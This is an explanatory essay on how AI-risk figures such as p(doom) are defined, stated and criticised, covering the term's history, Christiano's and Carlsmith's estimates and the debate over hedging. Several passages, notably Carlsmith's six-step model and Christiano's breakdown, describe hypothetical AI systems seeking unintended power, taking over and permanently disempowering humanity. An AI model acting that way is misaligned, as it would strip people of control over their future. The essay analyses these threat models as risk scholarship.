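# Stated probability estimates and academic hedging in the debate over AI risk

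## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is

Many people who work on artificial intelligence think it could one day cause a larger disaster than any technology has so far, possibly even killing everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the worry that people might turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. No such disaster has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. When journalists, officials and colleagues ask how likely one is, some people give a percentage, while others, including many academics, describe the risk only in words.

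Two researchers who have read the same papers and hold the same belief might express it differently. One might say, "I think there's about a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity this century." The other might say, "It's plausible that AI could wipe out humanity this century, and we can't rule it out." A listener can tell from the percentage that the first speaker rejects both 1% and 60%, while the second statement is consistent with either. However, the percentage can suggest that someone has measured the risk, and nobody has.

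A stated probability of AI catastrophe expresses a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Hedges such as "plausible" and "can't rule it out" qualify a claim in words instead of giving a number.

A stated probability of AI catastrophe is a credence, which describes how strongly a person expects the catastrophe. The probabilities in a mortality table are instead calculated from past cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a critique of AI doom estimates, opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who worked through parish death records in 1662 and found that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. There are no such records for AI catastrophes. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, someone who puts the chance at 20%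 does not mean that doom has followed in 20% of some set of past cases.

*How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, uses a thought experiment to show how strong a belief a figure such as 10% expresses. A genie offers to replace the world's actual future with one spin of a wheel, which comes up "lose" with probability p and "win" otherwise. Everybody should spin if p is 0, and nobody should if p is 1, because the wheel then dooms the world for certain. Somewhere in between, each person switches from spinning to leaving the world alone, and the value of p at that point is the person's credence in doom. Someone at 10% would accept a wheel with a 9% chance of losing and refuse one with 11%. The offer makes sense only to someone who knows what "lose" means, and a commenter on the post pointed out that "doom" needs a definition too.

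False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. Probabilities of AI catastrophe are open to this charge because few people could say whether they would refuse the wheel at 11% and accept it at 9%. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios. That implies a one in ten thousand chance of survival, while 99.9% would imply one in a thousand, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish the two. Most people who give numbers claim far less precision. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50% in a magazine essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), and said he was not claiming precision, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

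### How "p(doom)" entered the language

People usually call these figures p(doom), after the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, though speakers differ on the details.

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that a programmer, Tim Tyler, left on LessWrong in May 2009. LessWrong is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in sound reasoning and, from early on, in the dangers of AI. Tyler meant doom from any cause, not just AI, and he was a sceptic. He called the end of the world probably the most repeated incorrect prediction of all time, and wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He suggested attention-seeking as one reason, noting that people took notice when the astronomer Martin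 Rees printed a probability of 0.5 in *Our Final Century*.

He soon applied the abbreviation to AI. In 2010 he advised anyone curious about p(doom) not to ask the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because it depended on donations from people who wanted it to save the world. There are few records of the term from the next decade. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used it in a published discussion with MIRI in late 2021, but it is unclear whether he got it from Tyler or came up with it independently.

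The term p(doom), which Cosmos Institute describes as originally an inside joke, became widely known in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public, and by the summer news outlets were explaining p(doom) to general readers. The shorthand had worked among people who knew each other's assumptions, but most of the new audience didn't know them.

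### Which disaster, by when, and on what condition

Someone who says only "my p(doom) is 20%" hasn't said what would count as doom, by what date it would happen, or whether the figure assumes someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything.

The meaning of a stated probability depends most on which event it refers to. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow for eventual recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity never recovers. Existential risks include extinction, the permanent disempowerment of living people by AI systems, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. In conversation, "doom" may cover all of these or only extinction. If it means only extinction, a person who expects AI to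 kill nearly everybody but keep a few thousand people for study could truthfully answer "close to zero". *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, criticizes people for quoting a single starting estimate for doom, because extinction and disempowerment deserve quite different estimates and may call for different remedies.

A stated probability of doom can depend almost entirely on how doom is defined, as the estimates of David Duvenaud show. Duvenaud is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at Anthropic testing AI systems for alignment. In an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he defined doom as a world in 2100 in which almost everything he values has been lost, and put its probability at 70 to 80%. His main fear is that beings that care about growth and little else will outcompete and displace humans, much as species have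 always displaced one another. Wiblin then asked what the figure would be if a future full of such beings counted as a good one. Duvenaud said 5 or 10%, mostly for the chance that some unshakeable power locks in bad values. His estimate fell by a factor of about ten because that future no longer counted as doom, although his forecast of what will happen had not changed.

Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Duvenaud's estimate runs to 2100. Other people count from whenever sufficiently powerful AI arrives.

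Then there is the question of what the speaker takes for granted. Irving's sentence in his essay gives about a 50% chance that we all die "because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems". A reader could take that as an overall forecast, or as a forecast for a world in which somebody does develop them. Later that month, on the social network X, he attached the condition explicitly: 50% if superintelligence is created. For a catastrophe that only superintelligence could cause, the two kinds of figure are related like this, with the upright bar meaning "given":

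P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom | superintelligence)

So a person who shares Irving's 50% but sees only a 40% chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century has an overall p(doom) of 20% for the century. That person and Irving would quote different figures even though they agree about how dangerous superintelligence is.

A less obvious condition is what people do about the danger. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) objects that a figure with no such condition attached looks like a constant of nature, when it could go up or down a lot with human behaviour. (The word "doom" doesn't help here, since it suggests that the outcome is inevitable. *What is "p(doom)"?* specifies that the term means only the probability that a catastrophe happens.)

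Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, published a breakdown of his estimates in April 2023 after people misread numbers he had quoted on a podcast. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces it. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, with 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points for deaths through takeover and 9 for deaths through other routes, such as a more destructive war. He gave 46% to humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. That total includes the takeover and the additional deaths, and leaves 15 points for everything else. By "most humans" he meant more than half, so none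 of the three figures is strictly a probability of extinction. Six days after he published the breakdown, a newspaper ran a headline giving his estimate as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom".

Christiano said that readers should not take his breakdown as precise, though it looks that way. He told them to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The second digit in 22% comes from adding 15 and 7, so it shows how the parts fit together but very little about the evidence.

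His figures also take into account people's best efforts to prevent the disaster. In a comment on the post, a reader put the risk at 95% or more if governance was absent or ineffective. Christiano replied that his own 15% for human-built systems would rise to about 50% if people made no effort to avoid takeover. The two still disagree, but by much less than the gap between 95% and 15% suggests. Christiano also doubted whether "no effort" describes a coherent scenario, and called this a serious ambiguity.

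The table sets some public estimates beside the terms that their speakers attached to them. A dash means that the figure circulates without any.

| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | By when | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the funder Open Philanthropy, August 2022 | 10–90% | AI takeover | – | Transformative AI arrives very soon |
| Paul Christiano, April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | – | Includes efforts at prevention |
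| | 20% | Death of most humans | Ten years after powerful AI | Same |
| | 46% | Future "irreversibly messed up" | Ten years after powerful AI | Same |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, August 2025 | About 12% | "Doom" | – | – |
| | At least 9% | Extinction | 2050 | – |
| David Duvenaud, to Wiblin, August 2025 | 70–80% | Loss of almost everything he values | 2100 | – |
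| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as reported by Axios | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | – | – |
| "15", the pseudonymous founder of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, September 2026 | Under 1% | Extinction | 2100 | Includes expected human intervention |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | – | Superintelligence is created |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, October 2026 | 5–50% | Humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role | – | Varies with the definition of doom |

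Averaging this column would be a mistake, and even comparing two rows takes some care. Christiano's 46% for the broad event is almost four times Buterin's 12%. For mass death, Christiano's 20% is only about twice Buterin's 9%, and the time frames differ, since Christiano counts from the arrival of powerful AI and Buterin counts to 2050. Buterin evidently thinks that if AI goes badly wrong, it will probably kill everyone, and soon. Christiano puts more than half of his 46% on futures in which most people survive the first ten years after powerful AI arrives.

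The ranges also differ in kind. Aaronson's runs from 5 to 50% because he lets the meaning of "doom" vary. Karnofsky's comes from his remark that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90%, which is not really an estimate. He was discussing a scenario that already assumed transformative AI was close.

### Who gives numbers and who hedges

People inside the AI industry and the safety field usually express their estimates as a numerical p(doom), Axios reports. Forecasters and rationalists do the same. Academics outside those circles more often hedge, even when, like the mathematician Timothy Gowers, they are plainly comfortable with probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because "I don't really know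 how much I ought to be worried about it". He specifies that he means only extinction by AI. He also argues that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The calculation works if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point off the total probability, and he doesn't need to state that total to make it.

The division is far from strict. Duvenaud and Aaronson are both professors. Duvenaud went higher, to 85%, in *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*, an April 2025 episode of Liron Shapira's interview show. Shapira routinely asks his guests for a figure. AI researchers in general give one when surveyed, and the field's Turing Award winners differ in their practice.

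Some of the best-known people in the industry hedge. Lists of p(doom) figures show Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at "more than 0%". Altman said the risk is big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis said it is worth researching really carefully. Although "more than 0%" is written as a percentage, it excludes almost nothing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, has personally put the probability of AI catastrophe above 95%, but the institute's statement of its position, *The Problem* (2024), gives its research scientists' view without a percentage or a hedge. It states that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. The document does hedge about timing, saying that MIRI would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

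## The case for giving a number

Most people who give a percentage for the risk of AI catastrophe admit that they are guessing. They defend doing so by arguing that everyone else in the debate is guessing too, and that a guess is more useful to other people as a number than in words.

### What words leave out

The blogger Scott Alexander argues for percentages in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, using the example of a space mission. A team of experts reports that humans are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase would describe reaching Pluto by then, which would take a lot of luck, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. The team could coin more phrases, but everybody would have to learn what each one meant. People already know the percentage scale, which has about a hundred options instead of the two in "likely" and "unlikely". A space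 agency might plan quite differently for a 5% chance of success than for a 25% chance.

The philosopher Toby Ord made the same complaint about words in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He warned that a "grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%, according to *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a critique of his approach. The critic replies that nobody knows much more than that about an unprecedented long-term risk, so "grave risk" may be as accurate as a speaker can honestly be.

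Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. About ten percentage points of this came from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, according to *Critical Review of The Precipice*. He started from what he took to be the expert community's view, that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. His estimate of one in ten for unaligned AI therefore implies a risk of about one in five if such AI arrives. He said his figures would have been substantially higher if he had not allowed for the efforts he expected people to make against the danger.

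Ord also said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts the AI estimate anywhere from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers show only the right order of magnitude, but worries that readers will anchor on them anyway.

Even a number this loose lets people work out how far apart they are, which they couldn't do with words like "grave" and "modest". Ord imagined a sceptic who put the AI risk at one in 100, and argued that it wouldn't take much evidence to get from one view to the other. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 99 and Ord's are 1 to 9, so the sceptic would reach Ord's position after seeing evidence 11 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. Ord added that the two might not differ much in practice, because either probability would make the risk a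 global priority.

### A rough number against a gut feeling

Critics often say that people make these figures up. Alexander agrees but defends the practice in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). He recalls a class at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, in which a student refused to estimate how likely his computer was to break down in a given month. The student said that it might or might not happen, and that any number would be made up. Alexander answers that even a made-up 5% reflects the student's knowledge that computers seldom break. If the true figure is 20%, the guess is off by a factor of four but still better than no information.

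That only shows that a made-up number is better than nothing, and Alexander concedes that the serious alternative is intuition. His main example is a well-known problem about mammograms. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it test positive, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most doctors say about 80%. If a doctor can't remember how common breast cancer is and guesses 3%, the calculation gives about 20%, which is too high but far closer than the intuitive answer of 80%.

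The example makes the method look a little better than it is, because the doctor guesses only one input. Studies have measured the other two, and nobody disputes the formula. Someone estimating the chance of AI catastrophe has to guess every input and choose the formula as well. Alexander also doesn't want arithmetic to always overrule intuition. He says made-up numbers can lead a person to hand everything they own to a cult, and that gut feeling is good at preventing this. He wants to use both because they go wrong in different ways.

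In the comments, a reader, James Goulding, objected that when somebody says a computer has a 0.05 probability of failing, he assumes the figure comes from a technical manual. If the speaker says "a fairly small chance", he understands that nobody has looked into it. On this view, hedging in words usefully tells listeners that the speaker's analytic confidence is low, meaning that the judgement rests on little evidence or analysis. Alexander agreed that people must label made-up numbers as made up.

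In his later essay, he goes further and argues that a probability shouldn't convey analytic confidence at all. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. So does a coin you know is biased, if you have no idea which way. You know much more about the fair coin, but the number is the same because it describes the balance between the outcomes. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a figure can ask. This seems right about what probabilities mean, but Goulding's practical point still holds, because people who read a number in a headline can't ask.

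### Numbers that other people can check

A decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a government could remove a risk of catastrophe by spending C, and the catastrophe would cost L. The spending is worth it in expectation if the probability of catastrophe is above C/L, so a government that refuses to spend is acting as if the probability were lower. If the catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much as the precaution, refusing amounts to a bet that the risk is under 0.1%. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues more generally that our actions often express "bets" about the future even if nobody has made a forecast.

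The argument proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A decision shows only whether someone's estimate of the probability is above or below a threshold, and that threshold depends on how they see the costs. A minister can reasonably refuse funding without having a particular probability in mind. Still, a statement such as "we are treating this as less than one in a thousand" gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

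In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe some risks as "negligible". A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, counts this as a forecast in words. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would increase existential risk, and that good policies are compatible with a range of estimates. The manager wants them to say how large the increase would be and what the range is.

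An example in the same reply makes a stronger case for numbers than its author intended. It is meant to show how two people can find out where they differ. A sceptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would move to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person thinks such an attack is 80% likely, so it would raise their estimate only to 10.2%. But the sceptic's numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one in a thousand risk after it already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely, though I'd worry more after a big cyberattack", nobody could have caught the mistake.

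Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. In December 2021 *Foreign Policy* argued that Moscow probably wouldn't move on Ukraine. In late January President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and on 9 February Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". It is hard to tell from these statements whether the danger was growing. The combined forecast on Metaculus stood at 34% on 15 December and 45% on 28 January, then jumped overnight to 70% on 11 February. Those figures show which way forecasters' opinion was moving, and how fast. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success picked out afterwards is little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are, and nobody will be able to score a forecast of human extinction in the same way.

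People who give numbers also worry about how listeners will interpret a refusal to give one. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning from "we have no idea how AI will go" to "it'll be fine". Complete uncertainty doesn't support that conclusion, and if anything it should alarm people, because they can't rule out the worst. Alexander is criticizing published arguments, and he doesn't show how often ordinary listeners make the same mistake. The practical fear is that an official ranking twenty risks, only nineteen of which have probability estimates, will treat the missing estimate as zero.

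### How the norm took hold

The habit of stating credences spread through a few connected communities. LessWrong and CFAR taught it as part of clear thinking. It was also common in effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and often have to compare causes with very little data. The Effective Altruism Forum's introductory reading includes an essay by Katja Grace, who later became known for her surveys of AI researchers. She argues that even if intuition assessed probabilities better than explicit thinking does, it would probably make sense to turn the intuitions into numbers and combine them with other information.

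*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* describes prizes offered in 2022 by the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund would pay up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities on three propositions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One was that, if anyone developed AGI by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential because it lost control of AGI. The fund would have struggled to pick winners if it had only called the risk "plausible". It dissolved after Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the practice of stating probabilities continued.

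Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied these groups from the outside, argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that the overlapping circles form one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine four practices that reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a reading group, follows the debates on the forums, takes a job building language models at a tech company and still reads the forums in the evenings. Such careers help to explain why people in AI companies now talk about their p(doom). *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits the study with identifying a risk of monoculture, in which close networks and a common jargon give a small group influence while narrowing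 the range of its ideas.

Where the habit of giving probabilities came from affects how much weight to give agreement between estimates, though it doesn't settle whether the habit is a good one. When Samotsvety, a team of prize-winning forecasters, produced its own figures for AI risk, most of the members had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weeks. Any similarity between their numbers and his is therefore only partly independent confirmation. Carlsmith acknowledges the same problem in his own case, writing that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected" for being worried about it.

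### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2021, is probably the best-known attempt to show the reasoning behind a probability estimate. It deals with one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humans permanently lose control. He splits this into six steps and gives a credence for each, assuming the earlier ones have come true.

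| Step, by 2070 and given the steps above | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
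| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the result to 5%, and says he would add a point or two for disasters that don't fit all six steps.

Carlsmith gives reasons for his credences, so a reader can reject one and keep the rest. He allows a 20% chance that the incentives won't exist, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do the work that seems to need a planning agent. He goes no higher than 65% for the trillion dollars of damage because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to react. He also thinks a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control. A reader who thinks engineers will find it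 fairly easy to build systems that don't seek power might change his 40% on that question to 10%, which would lower the total to 1.3%.

Small disagreements compound quickly, though. If you raise each of the first five credences by ten percentage points and leave the last alone, the product rises from 5% to 12%. Lowering them by ten points instead reduces it to 1.8%. Two people who differ only moderately on each step could therefore reach final estimates that differ by a factor of more than six. When Carlsmith tried his own low-end and high-end values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

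In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%. The note gives only the new total. Faster AI progress alone would not easily explain the change, because even certainty that the systems would be possible by 2070 would have raised his product only to 7.9%. He had probably also become more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps.

### Whether multiplying steps makes the answer too low

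Yudkowsky argues that a writer can use such calculations to make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses the objection, which could apply to his own calculation in several ways.

People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. A forecaster estimating whether humanity loses control for good has to assume that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning. That world is probably worse at handling AI than ours looks today, so a forecaster who pictures today's world will give too low a number.

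People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100%. Suppose an event requires ten steps and each really has a 99% chance. The event is then about 90% likely. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step would put it at about 35% at most.

The disaster could also happen even if one of the steps didn't. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of the kind of catastrophe he describes.

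He replies to the rest that using fewer steps has its own bias, because it can hide how many things have to happen. He adds that a flaw in one method doesn't make another better, and that some events do depend on many conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reframed the steps to describe humanity avoiding disaster, and got about 95% for safety. He admits that this doesn't prove much, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

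The same bias can also make the risk look too high. A pessimist might list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and give each a 60% chance, which puts the chance of survival below 5%. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust long chains in general, but it doesn't show that the risk is higher than Carlsmith thought.

A single product also hides how unevenly the risk may be spread, which Bates examines in *Dissolving AI Risk*. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 30% or 90%, and nobody knows which. The average for each step is 60%, and the product of the averages is 4.7%. But in about two thirds of the 64 possible combinations the overall risk is 2% or less, while in one it is 53%. The 4.7% is enough for someone placing a single bet, but someone deciding whether to pay for more research would also want to know that we probably live in a fairly safe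 world and might live in a very dangerous one.

### What the decimals in 17.42% mean

Carlsmith rounded his answer, but a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who tried a similar exercise in 2025 did not. The writer gave probabilities to most of the eleven claims that Shapira had collected, each of which would prevent doom if true. One of these probabilities, an 80% chance that things go well once people have solved the problem of aligning superintelligence, was "based on nothing but vibes". Combined, the probabilities gave a p(doom) of about 37.5%.

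The writer thought this initial estimate was far too high and multiplied it by three further numbers: 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) gave much lower figures, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem alarmed. The result was 3.38%.

The three adjustments multiply to 0.09, so, as a commenter noticed, the final figure could never exceed 9%, regardless of the eleven claims. The writer also called the adjustments Bayes factors but wrongly multiplied the probability by them, when a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.054 to 1, or a probability of 5.1%, which is about one and a half times the published figure.

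A year later the writer announced a new p(doom) of 17.42%. It would be easy to take this for a report that the danger had grown fivefold. In fact the step-by-step estimate had gone up only to 42.22%, and with the old adjustments the final figure would have been 3.8%. Nearly all of the increase came from the writer's decision to drop two of the adjustments and replace the other with a weighted average. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and the writer gave it 60% of the weight:

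0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The decimals, like the second digit of Christiano's 22%, let a reader check the sum but don't show how finely the writer can judge the risk. The writer called the 60% weight largely arbitrary, and changing it to 59% would move the answer to 17.83%. The answer would be 9% with a weight of 80%, which the writer remembered giving the superforecasters the year before, and 26% with a weight of 40%.

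## The case for declining to give a number

The inputs to the calculation that produced 17.42% were mostly one person's hunches, so a reader can check every step and still have no reason to believe the answer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every published probability of extinction from AI has much the same weakness. They think that a forecaster who wants a government to act on a probability owes that government a justification, and that nobody has one.

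They write that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, anyone would ask to see the evidence. They think people forget to ask for it when the subject is AI because percentages usually come from some grounded method, so even a guess looks better supported as a percentage than as a sentence.

### Three ways to justify a probability

They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing the answer from a model the sceptic also trusts, or asking the sceptic to rely on the forecaster's judgement.

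Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as the records of other drivers in the same city. If they sorted drivers by age or type of car instead, the estimate might shift by 20% or so, which is still good enough for setting a premium. Political events are harder to classify. When Greece looked as if it might leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever done so. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested counting a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps us judge whether anyone can build superintelligence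 or would lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster is unsure about.

Some who decline to give a number say that AI extinction has no reference class, though they add that this is a matter of degree. The problem may instead be that it has too many. Forecasters who compare AI to encounters between societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, will estimate a high probability of disaster, while those who compare it to earlier inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, will estimate a low one. Forecasters can't tell from the historical record which comparison is right, so they have to choose, and their choice largely determines the estimate.

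Their example of a trusted model comes from "The Adventure of the Six Napoleons", in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. He can do this because he knows the man is searching methodically for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, and the story treats the rest of the man's behaviour as predictable. Outside fiction, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroid impacts, because these are a purely physical process. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would help to predict when somebody could build such a system, but not whether people could control it.

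Carlsmith's 5% rests on judgement, even though his six steps look like a model too. His multiplication is sound, but he reached each of the six credences by weighing arguments.

Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities of this kind "feelings dressed up as numbers". They accept that a good record can sometimes justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimates of geopolitical events, but they don't think it can for extinction. Skill at calling elections may not carry over to AI, and they calculate that no realistic number of scored forecasts would expose somebody who habitually overestimates very rare events. Training in how to weigh evidence also can't make up for a lack of it. When they read the explanations that forecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, they found the sort of speculation that anyone might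 come up with. In one scenario, an AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

These arguments show that the estimates are poorly supported, which most of the people who give them would admit, but not that they are useless. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say they are useless either. They have no objection to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They object to using these particular forecasts in public policy because they consider them extremely unreliable, and they accept that this could change.

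They are also happy for governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, because milestones occur often enough for forecasters to build a track record. They even agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. But the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought such exams revealed very little about whether AI could replace workers, let alone about extinction.

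*Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the more radical objection that nobody can even list the events that advanced AI might cause. It considers this worse than Knightian uncertainty, which it describes as the difficulty of assigning probabilities to known events. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to add up the probabilities of every route to catastrophe. It is less of a problem for someone with a single credence in extinction, since we know what extinction would be without knowing how it might happen. The paper doesn't give up on numbers either, since it proposes that analysts systematically imagine catastrophes and then assign losses and probabilities to them.

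### Reasons the public can examine

Unlike a tipster who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby, an official who acts on a forecast owes people an explanation, and can only get it from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor base this requirement on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anybody can download and modify. Such a rule would burden the companies and people who benefit from these models to prevent a disaster that may never happen. If they ask why they should accept the restriction and the government replies that experts put the risk at 10%, they learn that some experts are worried but get no argument to examine.

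The same pair develop the point in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that people should think of AI like other powerful technologies and not as a potential superintelligence. They distinguish policies that restrict freedom, such as requiring a licence to develop certain models, from policies that don't, such as paying for research into defences. The legitimacy argument applies only to restrictive policies, so a government could spend heavily on AI safety research without meeting the same standard of proof.

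They think the principle also matters in practice, and cite the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars and advocates of progress, many of whom, in the authors' experience, felt that the government was exceeding its authority for reasons they didn't share. This impression comes from people who took a side in the wider dispute, but it is easy to believe.

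The legitimacy argument is really about explanation rather than numbers, though. A minister who banned open models because catastrophe was "plausible" would have explained as little as one who cited 10%, and much less than one who set out in detail how the models could lead to disaster, with or without a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the number can hide the lack of an explanation. They describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather skip the figures. They call the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagree with it. That statement gives no probability and says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

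Their principle is also very demanding, because reasonable people can reject almost any claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet. A government that followed it strictly could not restrict AI until experts agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge at the start of their essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

### Matching the words to the evidence

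Academics have another reason to avoid percentages, unrelated to government. The wording of a claim in a scientific paper usually indicates what kind of work supports it, so a hedge describes the state of the evidence as much as the likelihood of the event. "We measured" and "the results suggest" describe different amounts of support, and "may" often means that the authors have an argument but no data. Like Goulding with his technical manual, readers expect a percentage to come from a count or a model. A scientist who writes "10%" without a count or a model misleads them about the method, even if the number is an honest statement of belief.

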